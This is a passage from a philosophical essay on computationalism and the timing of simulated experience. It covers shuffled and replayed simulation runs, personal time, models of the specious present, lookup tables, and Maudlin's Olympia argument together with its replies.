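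The same test applies to the five moments. If the second computer produced M4 by luck, M4 would follow M3 as neatly as Fred follows Sam, but no personal time would connect them. If the computer started M4 from a saved state, personal time would connect M4 to the M3 of the earlier run. Each branch of Alice's life can have its own personal time, but her six experiences have no single one, because going from E3 to the second E2 erases a memory and the second E2 doesn't depend on E3.

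*Time Travel and Metaphysics* reports a difficulty that Wasserman (2017) raised for the definition. It is hard to find regularities general enough to order and measure the history of any object, whether a person, a particle or a time machine. A simulated person's life has many regularities, such as the ticking of her kitchen clock and the growth of her memories, though a programmer could easily make the clock run backwards. The dependence of one state on another is harder to fake, so that part of the definition is more reliable.

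Lewis says that personal time "isn't really time" but plays the role of time in the traveller's life. Pruss allows that internal time may be as real as external time, or more so. If Lewis is right, a computationalist can't satisfy Brian's thesis by appealing to causal order and has to reject it. Rejecting it is easier to defend than it first appears, because internal and external order always match in everyday life, so our confidence that green must really come later could be confidence about either.

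### When external time gives no answer

Relativity makes external time an even worse candidate for setting the order the simulated person lives through. All observers agree on which of two events came first if light has time to travel from one to the other. Otherwise, observers who are moving differently can disagree, and none of them is mistaken. Loewer notes in *Two Accounts of Laws and Time* that if no signal could travel between two events, neither is in the other's past or future.

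This creates a version of Alice's problem without a time machine. Suppose AliceTwo is on Earth and AliceThree is on Mars, when light takes ten minutes to travel between the planets. Alice has her second E2 on Earth and, one minute later by clocks on the two planets, her second E1 on Mars. For an observer on a spaceship flying from Earth towards Mars at more than a tenth of the speed of light, E1 happens first. If external time decides what Alice should dread, she should dread E1 according to the clocks on Earth but not those on the spaceship.

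All observers agree on the causal order of her states, as long as causes can't travel faster than light. Pruss (2020), in *Individuating substances by their matter*, considers a case where they can, in which God instantly moves a 20-year-old to a place 100 light-years away. For an observer travelling in the same direction at 19 per cent of the speed of light, the 20-year-old arrives while the same person is still a one-year-old at home. Above 20 per cent, the arrival comes before the birth. The person's departure still causes the arrival, so the causal order is definite even here.

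In the same month, Pruss reported a student's observation that parts of a brain move slightly differently and sit at different heights in the Earth's gravity, so time passes for them at slightly different rates. A sound and a pinch that coincide for one observer may happen at different times for another. Pruss thinks the order within a stream of consciousness can't depend on the observer, and he suggests that the mind may have its own timeline. But light crosses a brain in about half a nanosecond, and observers can disagree only about the order of events closer together than that. A nerve impulse lasts about a million times longer, and it's doubtful that experience has any order on the finer scale.

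Digital computers are a more practical example. A processor's voltages change continuously, so for part of each cycle some of them are between the levels that count as 0 and 1. In one common type of circuit, anything below 0.8 volts is a 0, anything above 2.0 volts is a 1, and values in between are undefined. A clock signal marks when each component's value counts as settled, but it reaches different components at slightly different times, so the first may change again before the last has settled. Pruss points out that there may then be no physical instant at which the whole software state exists. He says that a conscious computer would live in "software time", which is only loosely related to physical time.

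Even a simulation run in the normal order has no exact external time for each of its states. A state's successor is the state that the machine computes from it. Programmers already use this causal order to say what a program does next.

### Running the person backwards

Computing a day backwards can mean at least three things. Using saved states, the computer can produce M5, then M4, and so on down to M1, while each moment still runs forwards from its first state to its last. With a reversible rule, it can compute each state from the one that follows it in the simulated day. In both cases, the computer itself operates normally. In the third case, the machine's entire physical history runs in reverse.

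Using saved states seems to preserve the order the person lives through. The causal links inside each moment are the ordinary ones, so if she experiences a change within a moment, nothing makes her experience it backwards. The philosopher Tim Maudlin has made an argument about a person in the third situation. His book *The Metaphysics Within Physics* treats the laws of nature and directed time as basic features that generate the pattern of events, as Healey (2008) explains in a review with the same title.

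Critics of this view imagine a Doppelgänger, a person who goes through the same physical states as one of us but in reverse order. In this person, light leaves the eyes instead of entering them, and chemical signals return to the cells that released them. The critics say the Doppelgänger would feel just as we do and would be equally sure that time was passing. If so, a built-in direction of time makes no difference to anyone's experience.

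Loewer quotes Maudlin's reply that the critics assume what they need to prove. We can credit the Doppelgänger with a mind like ours only if the reversal makes no significant difference to the physical process, and the two sides disagree about exactly that. Maudlin makes a stronger claim about a world where time has no direction at all. He says that nothing happens there, and that even "pure functionalists" would find no minds in it. Pure functionalists believe that any material can support a mind if its states play the right roles, but they define those roles in temporal terms.

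Loewer answers that Maudlin is begging the question at least as much as his critics are. He favors the view that the direction of time comes from physical patterns, above all the increase of entropy (roughly, disorder). On this view, the inhabitants of a world with these patterns would feel time pass as we do, even if time had no built-in direction or had one that pointed the opposite way. Loewer grants that Maudlin's view is more intuitive, but he doesn't trust intuition about such matters and prefers the theory that assumes less.

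Maudlin's remark about functionalists bears on computationalism. The rule sₙ₊₁ = F(sₙ) specifies which state is next, and the disagreement is over whether "next" has to mean next in time. In Pruss's stacked Game of Life, it means one layer further along the z-axis. Maudlin would not accept that as a case of one state producing another. In Quanta Magazine's interview *A Defense of the Reality of Time*, he says, "The causal structure of the world depends on its temporal structure," and adds that no fundamental laws are purely spatial. If he is right, the stacked layers are only a pattern, like a printout of the day, and causal order can't create an internal time where there is no external time. His view is less of a problem for the shuffled day, because the computer produces each moment by an ordinary process in ordinary time.

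The reversible rule is the hardest of the three cases for someone who relies on causal order. In the example with remainders after division by 7, multiplying by 3 led from 1 to 4, and multiplying by 5 led back through the same states. If a person's states were computed in this backward order, her memory would still put 1 first, but external time and causal order would put it last. She would live from evening to morning and lose a little of her memory at every step, while believing in each state that she had just come from the state that usually precedes it. Lewis's definition would give her no personal time, because her memories accumulate in the opposite direction to causation.

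Computationalists can reply that multiplying by 5 is a different computation from multiplying by 3, so their theory doesn't say that the two produce the same experience. They then need to explain why the direction matters, since under a reversible rule each state determines the one before it as fully as the one after it. The two runs differ only in whether the operator started from the first or the last state of the day.

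## How short a piece of experience can be

The second computer shuffles long stretches of a day, and everything within each stretch runs forwards. But the equivalence argument also allows shorter stretches. If they are short enough, shuffling them breaks up things that the person seems to experience as wholes, such as a spoken word or a few notes of a tune.

Suppose that during M1 a radio in the simulated kitchen plays *do, re, mi* in one second, with each note lasting a third of a second. If the time step is one millisecond, the computer produces 1,000 states for the tune. In an ordinary run, the person hears *re* follow *do*. To tell whether she would still hear this if the computer produced the states in scattered pieces, we need to know what a piece must contain for her to hear one note follow another.

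An experience of *do* followed by an experience of *re* isn't enough for someone to hear one note follow the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Barry Dainton. Five people stand in line, facing a tennis match with their eyes closed, and each in turn opens them for an instant. The five experiences follow one another, but each person sees only a still scene, so nobody sees the ball move.

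### How long the present seems to last

In 1890, the psychologist William James popularized the term "specious present" for the short stretch of time that people seem to experience all at once. He took it from E. R. Clay, who wrote that all the notes in a bar of a song seem to the listener to be in the present.

Estimates of the specious present's length vary by a factor of ten, even without James's figure of about 12 seconds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Specious Present* lists about 0.3 seconds (Galen Strawson), half a second or less (Dainton), 0.75 seconds (Vittorio Benussi), 1 to 1.5 seconds (Michael Lockwood) and 2 to 3 seconds (Ernst Pöppel). Pöppel's evidence is mostly about other abilities, such as how accurately people can reproduce the length of a sound. The encyclopedia suggests a simple test of the longer figures, in which you clap three times, about a second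 apart, and check at the third clap whether you are still directly aware of the first. Most people will probably find that they only remember it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Relevant Empirical Findings*, listeners can hear two clicks as separate when they are only 2 or 3 milliseconds apart, but they need a gap of about 20 to 30 milliseconds to tell which came first. A red flash of 10 milliseconds followed immediately by an equally short green one looks like a single yellow flash. Robert Efron estimated that the briefest sound produces an experience lasting 120 to 170 milliseconds, while other estimates of the shortest experience go as low as 25 milliseconds. If these figures carry over to the simulated person, they apply to internal time, so her shortest experience of a sound would take at least 25 steps, and possibly more than 100.

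### Three models of hearing a tune

On the *snapshot model*, each instant of experience holds only what is present at that instant. When the person hears *mi*, she hears nothing else, though she may remember *do* and *re*. Thomas Reid held a view of this kind in the eighteenth century and concluded that, strictly speaking, nobody perceives motion without memory. Its main defender today, Philippe Chuard, accepts that we seem to experience change directly, but denies that we do. He attributes this appearance to the order of the snapshots, the gradual differences between them, our memories of earlier ones and our failure to notice small gaps.

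Critics reply that hearing a melody is nothing like hearing one note and remembering the others, because memories are fainter and less detailed than perceptions. The case of a patient known as L.M. also makes the snapshot model harder to believe. After brain damage, she could see objects but not their movement. Tea looked frozen as she poured it, and people were "suddenly here or there". She saw things in one place and then in another, as the model describes, but her vision was clearly not ordinary.

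Robin Le Poidevin has suggested a way to defend snapshots against such cases. If you stare at a waterfall and then look at the bank beside it, the bank seems to flow upwards without getting any higher. On his account, the visual system may register "pure motion" separately from change of place, so that a single snapshot can contain motion, and L.M. may have lost the ability to register it. That might work for vision, but critics see no reason to think hearing and the other senses each have a similar mechanism.

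On the *retentional model*, a very brief state of awareness also presents what has just passed. Edmund Husserl, who developed the best-known version from the work of his teacher Franz Brentano, distinguished three parts of such a state. When a person hears the notes *do*, *re*, *mi*, her awareness as *mi* sounds includes a primal impression of *mi*, retentions of *re* and *do* as just past, and a protention, an openness to whatever comes next. A retention differs from a faint echo, because if *do* were still sounding quietly, she would hear a chord.

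Retentionalists generally accept that anyone aware of a succession must be aware of it at one moment. This is similar to Bennett's Chord, which requires the ingredients of an experience to occur together. They then have to explain how a state with almost no duration can contain an experience of duration. Many answer that a representation need not share the properties of what it represents. The word "red" isn't red, and a brief state could represent three notes in a row without having three successive parts. In Geoffrey Lee's version, the state can last a short time, since neural processes do, but it is atomic, meaning that it has no shorter experiences as parts.

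In *The Pseudo-Time Arrow*, a Qualia Research Institute post, Gómez-Emilsson (2018) takes the unusually extreme view that a moment of experience most likely lasts less than a millisecond and carries its own arrow of time, built from layers of fading after-images. If so, even one of the 1,000 steps might be long enough. But the post assumes this duration without arguing for it from measurements, and it is hard to reconcile with estimates like Efron's.

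On the *extensional model*, an experience of succession takes time. Hearing *do* and hearing *re* are two parts of one longer experience, and the person experiences them together even though they don't happen at the same time. William Stern defended this view in 1897, calling the opposite assumption a "dogma". Dainton, Ian Phillips and Christoph Hoerl defend versions of it today.

John Foster noticed a puzzle for this model. If someone listening to a scale is aware of three notes at a time, she experiences *do-re-mi*, then *re-mi-fa*, then *mi-fa-so*. *Mi* is in all three, but she hears it only once. Foster's solution is that neighbouring experiences overlap, so her hearing of *mi* is a single event that is part of all three. Bertrand Russell had proposed something similar in 1915. He added that *do* and *re* can belong to one present, and *re* and *mi* to another, without *do* and *mi* sharing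 one. Otherwise the overlaps would join a whole waking day into a single present.

### The time of an experience and the time it presents

Phillips argues that experience has the temporal features it presents. If the person seems to hear *do* before *re*, her hearing of *do* comes before her hearing of *re*. His first premise is that experience can't systematically seem to have an order it lacks. His second is that people relying on reflection alone can judge the order of their experiences only from the order of the things they seem to perceive. So when *do* seems to come first, she will judge that she heard it first, and if the first premise is true, such judgements can't be systematically wrong.

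Phillips's principle covers order, simultaneity and relative duration, but not length in seconds. In *Experience and Time* (2009), he imagines recording an hour of activity in the brain of a subject called Rose and replaying it there in a few seconds. He thinks experience doesn't specify how long such events last by the clock, so his principle allows a simulation to run slowly as long as everything slows down equally. It would not allow *re* to come before *do* if "before" means earlier in external time. Temporal congruence, from the discussion of Pruss's gears, is a similar requirement.

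Phillips also denies that experience is a series of independent short slices. He takes stretches of several hundred milliseconds as basic and holds that what someone experiences at an instant depends on the stretch around it. Similarly, someone photographed in the middle of a step is walking at that instant only because of what her legs do just before and after it.

Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne, in *Time and the Observer* (1992), distinguish when a brain represents an event from when it represents the event as happening. A historian can write the chapter on 1815 before the chapter on 1789 and still put the events in the right order. Similarly, they argue, a brain can represent A as coming before B without representing A first.

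Their main example is the colour-phi experiment, by Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau. *Time Perception*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, credits the pair with reviving the study of illusory motion. A spot of one colour, say red, appears for 150 milliseconds, the screen goes blank for 50, and a spot of another colour, say green, appears a short distance away for 150. Viewers report a single spot that moves across and abruptly turns green about halfway. But the green spot doesn't appear until 200 milliseconds after the red one did, and the brain has no information about the new colour until then. It must work out the change afterwards and represent it as having happened earlier.

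Dennett and Kinsbourne compare two explanations. In the "Orwellian" one, the viewer sees a red spot and then a green one, with no movement between them, and the brain quickly rewrites the memory. In the "Stalinesque" one, the brain delays the experience until it has edited the movement in. The viewer would give the same report either way. They conclude that there is no fact about which explanation is right, because the brain has no single place or instant at which contents become conscious.

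The same dispute arises over touch. In an experiment by Frank Geldard and Carl Sherrick, a device tapped people five times at the wrist, five times further up the arm and five times at the elbow, and they felt evenly spaced taps travelling from wrist to elbow. Rick Grush, a retentionalist, thinks they first feel the second tap at the wrist, but the brain then revises the location and they forget having felt the tap there. Dainton suggests that the brain may wait before producing any experience. Grush objects that it would then have to wait all the time, for all the senses. Phillips finds it unsurprising that later taps affect what someone feels at the second tap, because he thinks the basic unit of experience is long enough to include them.

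Dennett and Kinsbourne's distinction is useful to anyone who thinks a shuffled tune can sound normal. They could say that the order of computing affects only when the computer represents the notes, and that the tune depends on what it represents. But the identical reports Dennett and Kinsbourne rely on don't show that there is no fact about what the viewer experienced, any more than identical reports after a pause show that nothing happened during it. Phillips also points out that time is a special case, because experience is "not just of time, but also manifestly in time", whereas an experience of red need not be red. And the delays in colour phi last a fraction of a second, so the brain could take that long to settle on a moving spot and still produce the experience of its movement in the right order.

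### Three cuts in one second of music

The computer can cut the tune in at least three ways. It can cut between the notes and produce *mi*, then *re*, then *do*, with each note running forwards. It can cut in the middle of *re* and produce the second half-second before the first. Or it can cut between all the steps and produce the 1,000 states in random order. Each time, it starts every piece from a saved state, so the content is the same as in the ordinary run. The table relies on the assumption that overlap on the extensional model means closeness in external time.

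| Cut | Snapshot model | Retentional model | Extensional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between notes | The snapshots of each note remain | *Mi* still comes with *re* and *do* as just past | She hears notes, but none following another |
| In the middle of *re* | The snapshots remain | The second half still presents *do* and the start of *re* as past | She hears *do-re* and *re-mi*, but not *re* as one unbroken note |
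| Between single steps | The snapshots remain, if they can be this short | She hears the succession if one step is enough to represent it | She hears no tune and probably no sound |

On the extensional model, the cut between notes harms the tune more than the cut through *re*. Every experience that includes two notes crosses the boundary between them, so a cut there destroys all of those experiences. The cut through *re* leaves two half-second pieces, each containing a change of note. A specious present of half a second, the top of Dainton's range, would just fit into each piece.

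A one-millisecond step contains very little of the music itself. If *do* is middle C, the air in the kitchen completes only about a quarter of a vibration in that time. This isn't a problem for a retentionalist, because a single state of the simulated brain can still represent the pitch.

After any of these cuts, the person will say she heard *do, re, mi*, because her later states contain the usual memories. An extensionalist who uses clock time has to say she is mistaken. If the computer produced her whole life in scattered milliseconds, she would be mistaken about her experience all the time, which conflicts with Phillips's first premise. Someone who accepts that premise must conclude either that she has no experience or that clock order is the wrong order to use.

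The retentional model doesn't guarantee that every cut is harmless, though it seems to. State 700 presents *do* as past only because of something about how it arose or what the program does with it, much as the word "red" represents red because people use it that way. A state cut off from both its origin and its use might be just a list of numbers. For Lee, there is also a limit within the experience itself. If an atomic experience takes 50 milliseconds of brain activity, a one-millisecond piece of that activity contains no experience.

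Husserl's own version may be even harder to reconcile with scattering. Phillips reads Husserl as holding that a retention is essentially connected to the past experience it retains and could not exist in an isolated moment. In *Consciousness, Time, and Memory*, Phillips argues that this threatens the whole division between retentional and extensional models. Hoerl, in *Temporal experience and the philosophy of perception*, also finds it surprisingly hard to say what separates the standard models. If Phillips is right about Husserl, it matters where the computer gets the state from which it starts *mi*. Unlike a state saved from a run in which *do* and *re* really occurred, a state that the computer hit on by luck would contain something that looks like a retention but retains nothing.

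Even Chuard can't assume that a shuffled tune would seem normal. He explains why experience seems continuous partly by the order of the snapshots and the gradual changes between them. A random shuffle removes both from external time, so only memory and the failure to notice gaps remain in his explanation. He could reply that these are enough, but then the order matters less than he suggested.

### What computationalism leaves open

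Computationalists can accept any of the three models. Their view links a whole run to an experience, but it doesn't settle whether hearing *do, re, mi* belongs to a single state, one step, or a chain of several hundred steps.

A digital simulation always contains the traces of the recent past that the retentional model needs, but this doesn't show that the model is true. Lee argues that information about the recent past can affect thought only if later brain states contain a trace of it. This is certainly true in the simulation, because the rule calculates each state from the previous one alone. If *do* can still affect what the person does during *mi*, her state at that point must contain some trace of it. But an extensionalist can agree that the trace exists and deny that it is the hearing of *do*. Carlos Montemayor, for example, treats retentions as mechanisms outside phenomenal consciousness.

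Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, considers a similar question about the language models behind chatbots, as they were in early 2024. Such a model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, with a separate computation for each. An operator could pause the process for any length of time between two tokens, or even partway through one, without changing the text. Shanahan resists the inference that any experience the model had would therefore be what James called a "glow-worm spark", lighting up one point and leaving everything else dark. The model uses the conversation so far whenever it computes a token, and its task is to predict what comes next, so nothing in its design rules out an awareness of the just-past and the about-to-come. This shows at most that the materials for a retentional present are available, and Shanahan claims no more. He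 seeks ways of speaking about such systems that have "poetic truth", and he suspects that there may be no hidden fact about how time would seem to them.

An extensionalist who is also a computationalist can try to argue that the scattered tune is still experienced as a tune, because experiences need to overlap causally rather than in clock time. On this view, the extended experience is a chain of perhaps 500 steps, each computed from the one before, and neighbouring experiences overlap because their chains share steps. Pausing for a century in the middle of *re* would not break the chain. Computing *mi* first from a saved state would not break it either, because that state belongs to a chain that already includes *do* and *re*.

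This reply gives up part of the extensional model's appeal, which was that hearing a succession is itself successive in the ordinary sense. Relative duration is a further problem. *Do* and *re* sound equally long, but if the computer stops for a century during *re*, hearing *re* takes a century longer. Measuring duration in steps makes the notes equal again, at about 333 steps each. But then, contrary to Phillips's claim, the experience no longer has the temporal features it presents, only a causal order and a number of steps that correspond to them.

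Foster introduced shared parts to explain why a listener hears each note only once, but they also have odd consequences when moments are computed out of order. When the second computer produces *mi* from a saved state, the *re* that leads to it is the one in the earlier run, not the one the second computer produces afterwards. A single experience of *re-mi* then begins in one run and ends in another, perhaps on a different machine centuries later. If the earlier run also continued to *mi*, the same hearing of *re* belongs to two experiences of *re-mi*.

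On the causal version, skipping steps can also change what the person hears. If a formula gave the state at the start of *mi* directly, without working through *re*, all the states of *mi* would be the same, so she would have the same memories and say the same things about the tune. But no causal chain would link *re* to *mi*, so she would hear *mi* without hearing it follow *re*. Computationalists who insisted on causal connection between the halves of Zuboff's divided brain have already accepted that a difference of this kind can matter, but here they would have to accept it within a single second of music.

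## Stored, replayed and repeated moments

A computer that has saved the states of a day can start from one of them and apply the rule, as the second computer does when it begins M4. It can also replay the states by loading each in turn. A replay is the easiest way to produce moments in any order, because it needs no formula, no reversible rule and no guess about how the morning ends. But the more the computer takes from storage, the less each state depends on the one before it, and the harder it is to argue that the computer is carrying out the original computation.

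### Four ways to get the next state

Aמcomputer can produce a sequence of states by repeatedly multiplying a number by 3 and keeping the remainder after division by 7. Starting from 1, the states are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4. To find out what each state depends on, someone could change the stored state from 3 to 5 just before the next step.

| How the computer gets the next state | Normal result after 3 | Result if someone changes the 3 to a 5 |
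|---|---|---|
| Applies the rule | 2 | 1 |
| Looks up the current state in a complete table | 2 | 1 |
| Loads the next state of a recording | 2 | 2 |
| Leaves the recording on the disk | nothing | nothing |

A fresh computation from a saved state belongs in the top row. The 3 may come from a disk, but the computer works out the 2 from the 3. This fits a definition of implementation from Chalmers, which the philosopher Frances Egan (2012) quotes. It requires the states of the computation to correspond one to one to types of physical state, and each transition between computational states to have a matching causal transition between the physical states. A replay doesn't meet the causal condition, because both numbers come from the disk and the 3 in memory plays no part in producing the 2.

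A complete table passes the test, so looking things up is not suspicious in itself. A logic gate in an ordinary processor behaves like a table with four rows, one for each pair of inputs. The important difference is how much a single table covers. A commenter on the LessWrong post *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation* considers tables for a whole brain, for its major regions, for single neurons and for one logical operation. The whole-brain table gives the state that follows from a starting state after any length of time, so a computer could use the starting state alone to find the tenth second of a pain without finding the ninth. With a table for each region, the computer has to combine the results at short intervals, so the regions affect one another again.

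In a mailing-list discussion, the programmer Hal Finney (1999) imagined replacing more and more of a conscious program's calculation with local tables, ending with a "humongous lookup table" that lists a reply to every possible conversation history. Finney reports that Moravec thinks such a table is no less conscious than an ordinary program that converses equally well. Anyone who disagrees has to say at which replacement consciousness disappears, or whether it fades gradually. A computationalist who thinks the steps of the calculation matter can answer that each larger table replaces some interaction between parts with a single lookup. On this view, it becomes indeterminate at some stage whether enough interaction is left for consciousness, as Mogensen suggested about the chips in Joe's brain.

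Nobody could build a complete table for a person, so a practical one would contain only the rows used in a particular run. It would give 2 after 3 but have no row for 5. The computer would in effect be playing a recording and checking its place as it went.

*Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* tentatively accepts that a replay is conscious, because the computer's working memory goes through the same states for the same lengths of time. But it has no explanation for why the same states wouldn't be conscious on the disk. The post also suggests recording every transistor during the original run, so that the replay includes the calculation as well as its results. Even in this more detailed replay, though, no state depends on another. If someone changed one of the recorded transistor states during the replay, the computer would still load the same next state.

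In the ethical puzzle, a computer simulates ten seconds of torture, saves every state and then loads the states in turn. Next, the operator encrypts the states with a short key and loses the key. Finally, the operator uses a one-time pad, a random key as long as the data, so the computer is just writing random bytes to memory. With a different pad, the same bytes would decode into a happy brain. If having the right states in memory is enough for pain, it is hard to say at which step the pain stops. Several commenters avoid this problem by arguing that the victim suffered when the computer calculated the states, and that loading them again adds no suffering.

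### Maudlin's Olympia

Anyone who rejects the replay because it would have ignored a changed state must again explain how something that never happened could affect an experience. Conscious Entities' *A new light on computation* (2012) describes a version of this problem that Mark Muhlestein discusses. A computer runs a conscious program, and a programmer then deletes every branch that the run didn't use. If the doorbell never rang, for example, the programmer can delete the instructions for answering it. The program can then follow only one course, which makes it look like a replay, even though the deleted instructions did nothing in the original run either.

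Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, turns this puzzle into an argument against computationalism. He doesn't rely on odd materials or slow running, neither of which he considers a good reason to deny that a machine is conscious. He asks how little a machine can do while it runs a conscious program, and argues that three claims can't all be true:

- *Supervenience.* Two systems with exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences, if any, during that period.
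- *Sufficiency.* For any experience, there is a program and an input such that every machine running that program on that input, through the right states, has the experience.
- *Necessity.* Nothing has an experience unless it carries out some nontrivial computation.

Maudlin begins with a machine called Klara, which runs a program that produces an experience such as a toothache. Klara could be made of anything, but he imagines clockwork with a row of water troughs as its tape. A full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. He rearranges the troughs Klara visits into the order of its visits, and gives Klara a map so that it can still find them. If Klara visits a trough twice, he adds a second trough at the position of the later visit and connects the two with a pipe, so that both always hold the same digit.

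He then replaces Klara with a simple arm that sweeps along the row from left to right. At each trough, the arm knocks out a plug, lets in water from a hose, or does nothing, whichever Klara would have done there. It makes all of Klara's changes in the right order, but it would make them whatever the troughs contained. The arm is replaying Klara's run, and Maudlin says that counting its sweep as enough for consciousness would make "a mockery" of the computational theory.

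To restore what the arm lacks, Maudlin adds a copy of Klara for every step, plus one to carry on after the last. A wooden block in each copy's gears holds it in the state Klara would have reached by that step. Each trough on the arm's path has a float, latched at the expected water level and chained to the block. When the arm arrives, the latch opens. If the water is at the expected level, the float stays in place. If not, the float rises or falls and pulls out the block, the copy takes over, and the arm stops.

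Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia. He defines its state as that of whichever copy is running or, if none is, the state that corresponds to the arm's position. On this definition, Olympia runs Klara's program on any tape. If someone empties a trough that should be full, the right copy starts in the right state and does what Klara would have done. Olympia therefore has Klara's counterfactual structure, and the sufficiency claim implies that it has a toothache when it runs on the expected tape.

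But on the expected tape, the floats don't move, the chains hang slack and the copies stand still. Only the arm does anything, and it does what it would do without the copies. The necessity claim implies that the arm alone has no toothache. The supervenience claim implies that Olympia has none either, because its activity is the same. Maudlin concludes that running a program can't be sufficient for experience, though he allows that having a certain computational structure may be necessary.

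Suppose someone hangs a thin metal plate between the gears of each copy, touching nothing, so that the gears would jam if the block ever came out. Or suppose the chains rust until they would snap if a float pulled them. Either change destroys the counterfactual structure, so the computationalist has to say that the toothache is gone, although everything that moves still moves as before. Maudlin compares this to removing pins that are far from the ball's path on a pinball table, which changes where other balls would have gone but not what happens to this one.

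He also applies the point to brains. Suppose researchers record every neuron in a brain during two periods, and the recordings match exactly. Between the two periods, someone cuts a connection that was inactive in both. A computationalist who thinks consciousness requires the full counterfactual structure must allow that the person might have been conscious in the first period but not the second.

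Maudlin points out that Zuboff's divided brain doesn't test computationalism the way his own imagined machine, Olympia, does, because the cartridges destroy the counterfactual structure. Olympia has that structure but still seems to lack something, which Maudlin thinks is active causal connection between the parts.

### Replies to Maudlin

Barnes, in *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991), argues that Olympia doesn't compute, because the input to a computation has to be an active cause of what the machine does. The water levels are such a cause in Klara, but on Olympia's normal run the arm would make the same movements at each trough even if the floats were missing. The sufficiency claim therefore doesn't apply to Olympia, and so doesn't imply that it has a toothache.

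Yudkowsky (1999), in *Subjective counterfactuals*, a message to the Extropians mailing list, describes machines that help to test this reply. Two of them have both a recording and a working rule. One computes each state and replaces it with the recorded state only if they differ. The other, machine Q, loads each recorded state and replaces it with the computed state only if they differ. In a normal run, the computed and recorded states always match. If someone changes the 3 to a 5, the first machine computes 1 but goes to the recorded 2, while machine Q goes to 1. So the first machine is caused like a computation but would respond like a replay, and machine Q is the other way round.

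The first machine fares better under Barnes's condition. Yudkowsky finds it extremely unintuitive that machine Q would be unconscious, but Q computes every state for the comparison before setting the result aside. It therefore contains many one-step computations, each starting from a recorded state, like the backward run from saved states. Olympia lacks even these, because its copies never move.

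Yudkowsky's deeper worry is that causal connection itself depends on what would have happened otherwise. If so, Barnes's appeal to active causes only brings the counterfactuals back. But something can cause a result even when a backup would have produced the same result. For example, a guard might stop a thief whom a second guard, waiting round the corner, would otherwise have stopped. Philosophers disagree about how to analyse such cases, but few would say that the first guard played no causal role.

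Barnes's reply is the strongest for a computationalist. It explains why the metal plate and the rusty chains make no difference. It also fits the domino example, where the two rows differ in what actually moves each domino, and spare dominoes standing to one side wouldn't matter. But if Barnes is right, a list of how a machine would respond to every input doesn't settle whether it has an experience, because Olympia has the right list. Maudlin suggests that the right level of description might be the pattern of causal process, so the reply saves computationalism by moving it closer to Maudlin's own view.

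Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, appeals to the dispositions of a machine's parts, such as a gate's disposition to output 1 when both its inputs are 1. On this view, computing consists in changes to the intrinsic properties of the working material, and idle machinery isn't needed. A machine can therefore run a program on some inputs even if it couldn't run it on others, so the program without its doorbell instructions can still compute an uninterrupted morning. Klein's later *Olympia and Other O-Machines* accepts that Olympia computes, but classes it with what Turing called O-machines, which get some answers from an "oracle" instead of working them out. Klein includes in this class any machine that merely reproduces a preset series of changes, which seems to cover a replay.

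In *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*, Bartlett (2012) argues that Klein's defense fails. Computationalists have to require that a system be sensitive to its input, or almost anything could count as computing and therefore as conscious. But this requirement again conflicts with the supervenience claim. Dispositions don't obviously help, because having one depends partly on how a thing would respond. Suppose a metal plate would block a gate's response to an input that never arrives. If the gate therefore loses its disposition, the plate has changed the computation even though nothing touched the plate.

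Klein could say that the gate keeps its disposition, just as a vase in thick bubble wrap is still fragile. In *Against the necessity of functional roles for conscious experience*, Bartlett reports Michael Antony's warning about this kind of reply. If someone connected a coffee cup to the right parts of a brain, the cup's temperature would cause a plan to get pain relief, so on a loose enough view the temperature already has the dispositions of pain. Klein can block this by counting only dispositions intrinsic to the working parts, since the temperature has this effect only when the cup is connected to a brain. But Olympia as a whole also has intrinsic dispositions to respond to other tapes, so Klein would have to explain why the working part is the arm rather than the whole machine.

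*Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, a reply to a similar argument by Bishop, defends counterfactual structure. It argues that systems that would behave differently must differ in some actual property, and that ordinary causal explanation relies on such facts all the time. The metal plate is an actual difference, but so are the missing pins in the pinball table, and they don't help to explain the ball's path.

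A case of Antony's that Bartlett discusses applies more directly to rearranged lives. Sam is in pain, and a signal from the part of his brain active in pain is halfway to the part that plans actions. At that instant, someone disables the planning part. If pain requires a state that is ready to cause plans for relief, Sam's pain stops before the signal has reached the damage. Antony thinks disabling an inactive part obviously can't do this. Bartlett agrees but thinks the intuition alone leads to a stalemate, because functionalists think the planning part's readiness helps make the state a pain. He argues instead that a change in an experience Sam is attending to would immediately affect what Sam is disposed to think, feel or do. Disabling the planning part can't affect Sam's immediate thoughts or behaviour, so it can't take away his pain.

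The second computer produces M3 last and then stops, so a pain at the end of M3, like Sam's, is cut off from its normal effects. A functionalist who says that Sam's pain stops has to say the same about the pain in the last instants of M3. On Bartlett's view, that pain is felt just as it would have been if M4 had followed.

### What the shuffled day keeps

If the second computer loads M4, M2, M5, M1 and M3 from a complete recording, no state causes the next, even within a moment. If someone changed the person's thoughts halfway through M4, the rest of M4 would load as before. The run fails Barnes's test and the test of the changed state. A replay in the original order also fails both tests, so the shuffling doesn't cause the failure. Computationalists who reject the shuffled replay should therefore reject the ordered one too.

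If the computer instead computes each moment afresh, the states within a moment cause one another in the usual way, but only two of the four links between moments remain. If someone changed the breakfast in the second computer's M1, M2 would not change, because the computer finished it two centuries earlier. Changing M1 in the earlier run, before that run saved its states, would have changed both M2 and M4.

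So the same-computation premise holds within each freshly computed moment but not for the second computer's day as a whole. The shorter the moments, the less of the computation the premise covers. If the computer starts every millisecond from a saved state, the second run contains only single steps, and computationalists who think an experience needs a chain of several hundred steps would conclude that the run contains no experience. If the moments are long, even the repeats of M1, M2 and M3 are proper computations.

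### Whether a second run adds anything

Finney replied to Yudkowsky the next day that these questions have no answer. He argued that a simulated person cannot tell from her experience how many runs there are, or whether the computer is calculating her states or loading them. If she thinks "this is the third run", she will think so on every run and be wrong on most of them. Finney concluded that there is no subjective fact about this and therefore no objective one. He called it "meaningless" to ask whether a replay is conscious, or whether a second run adds to the consciousness of the first.

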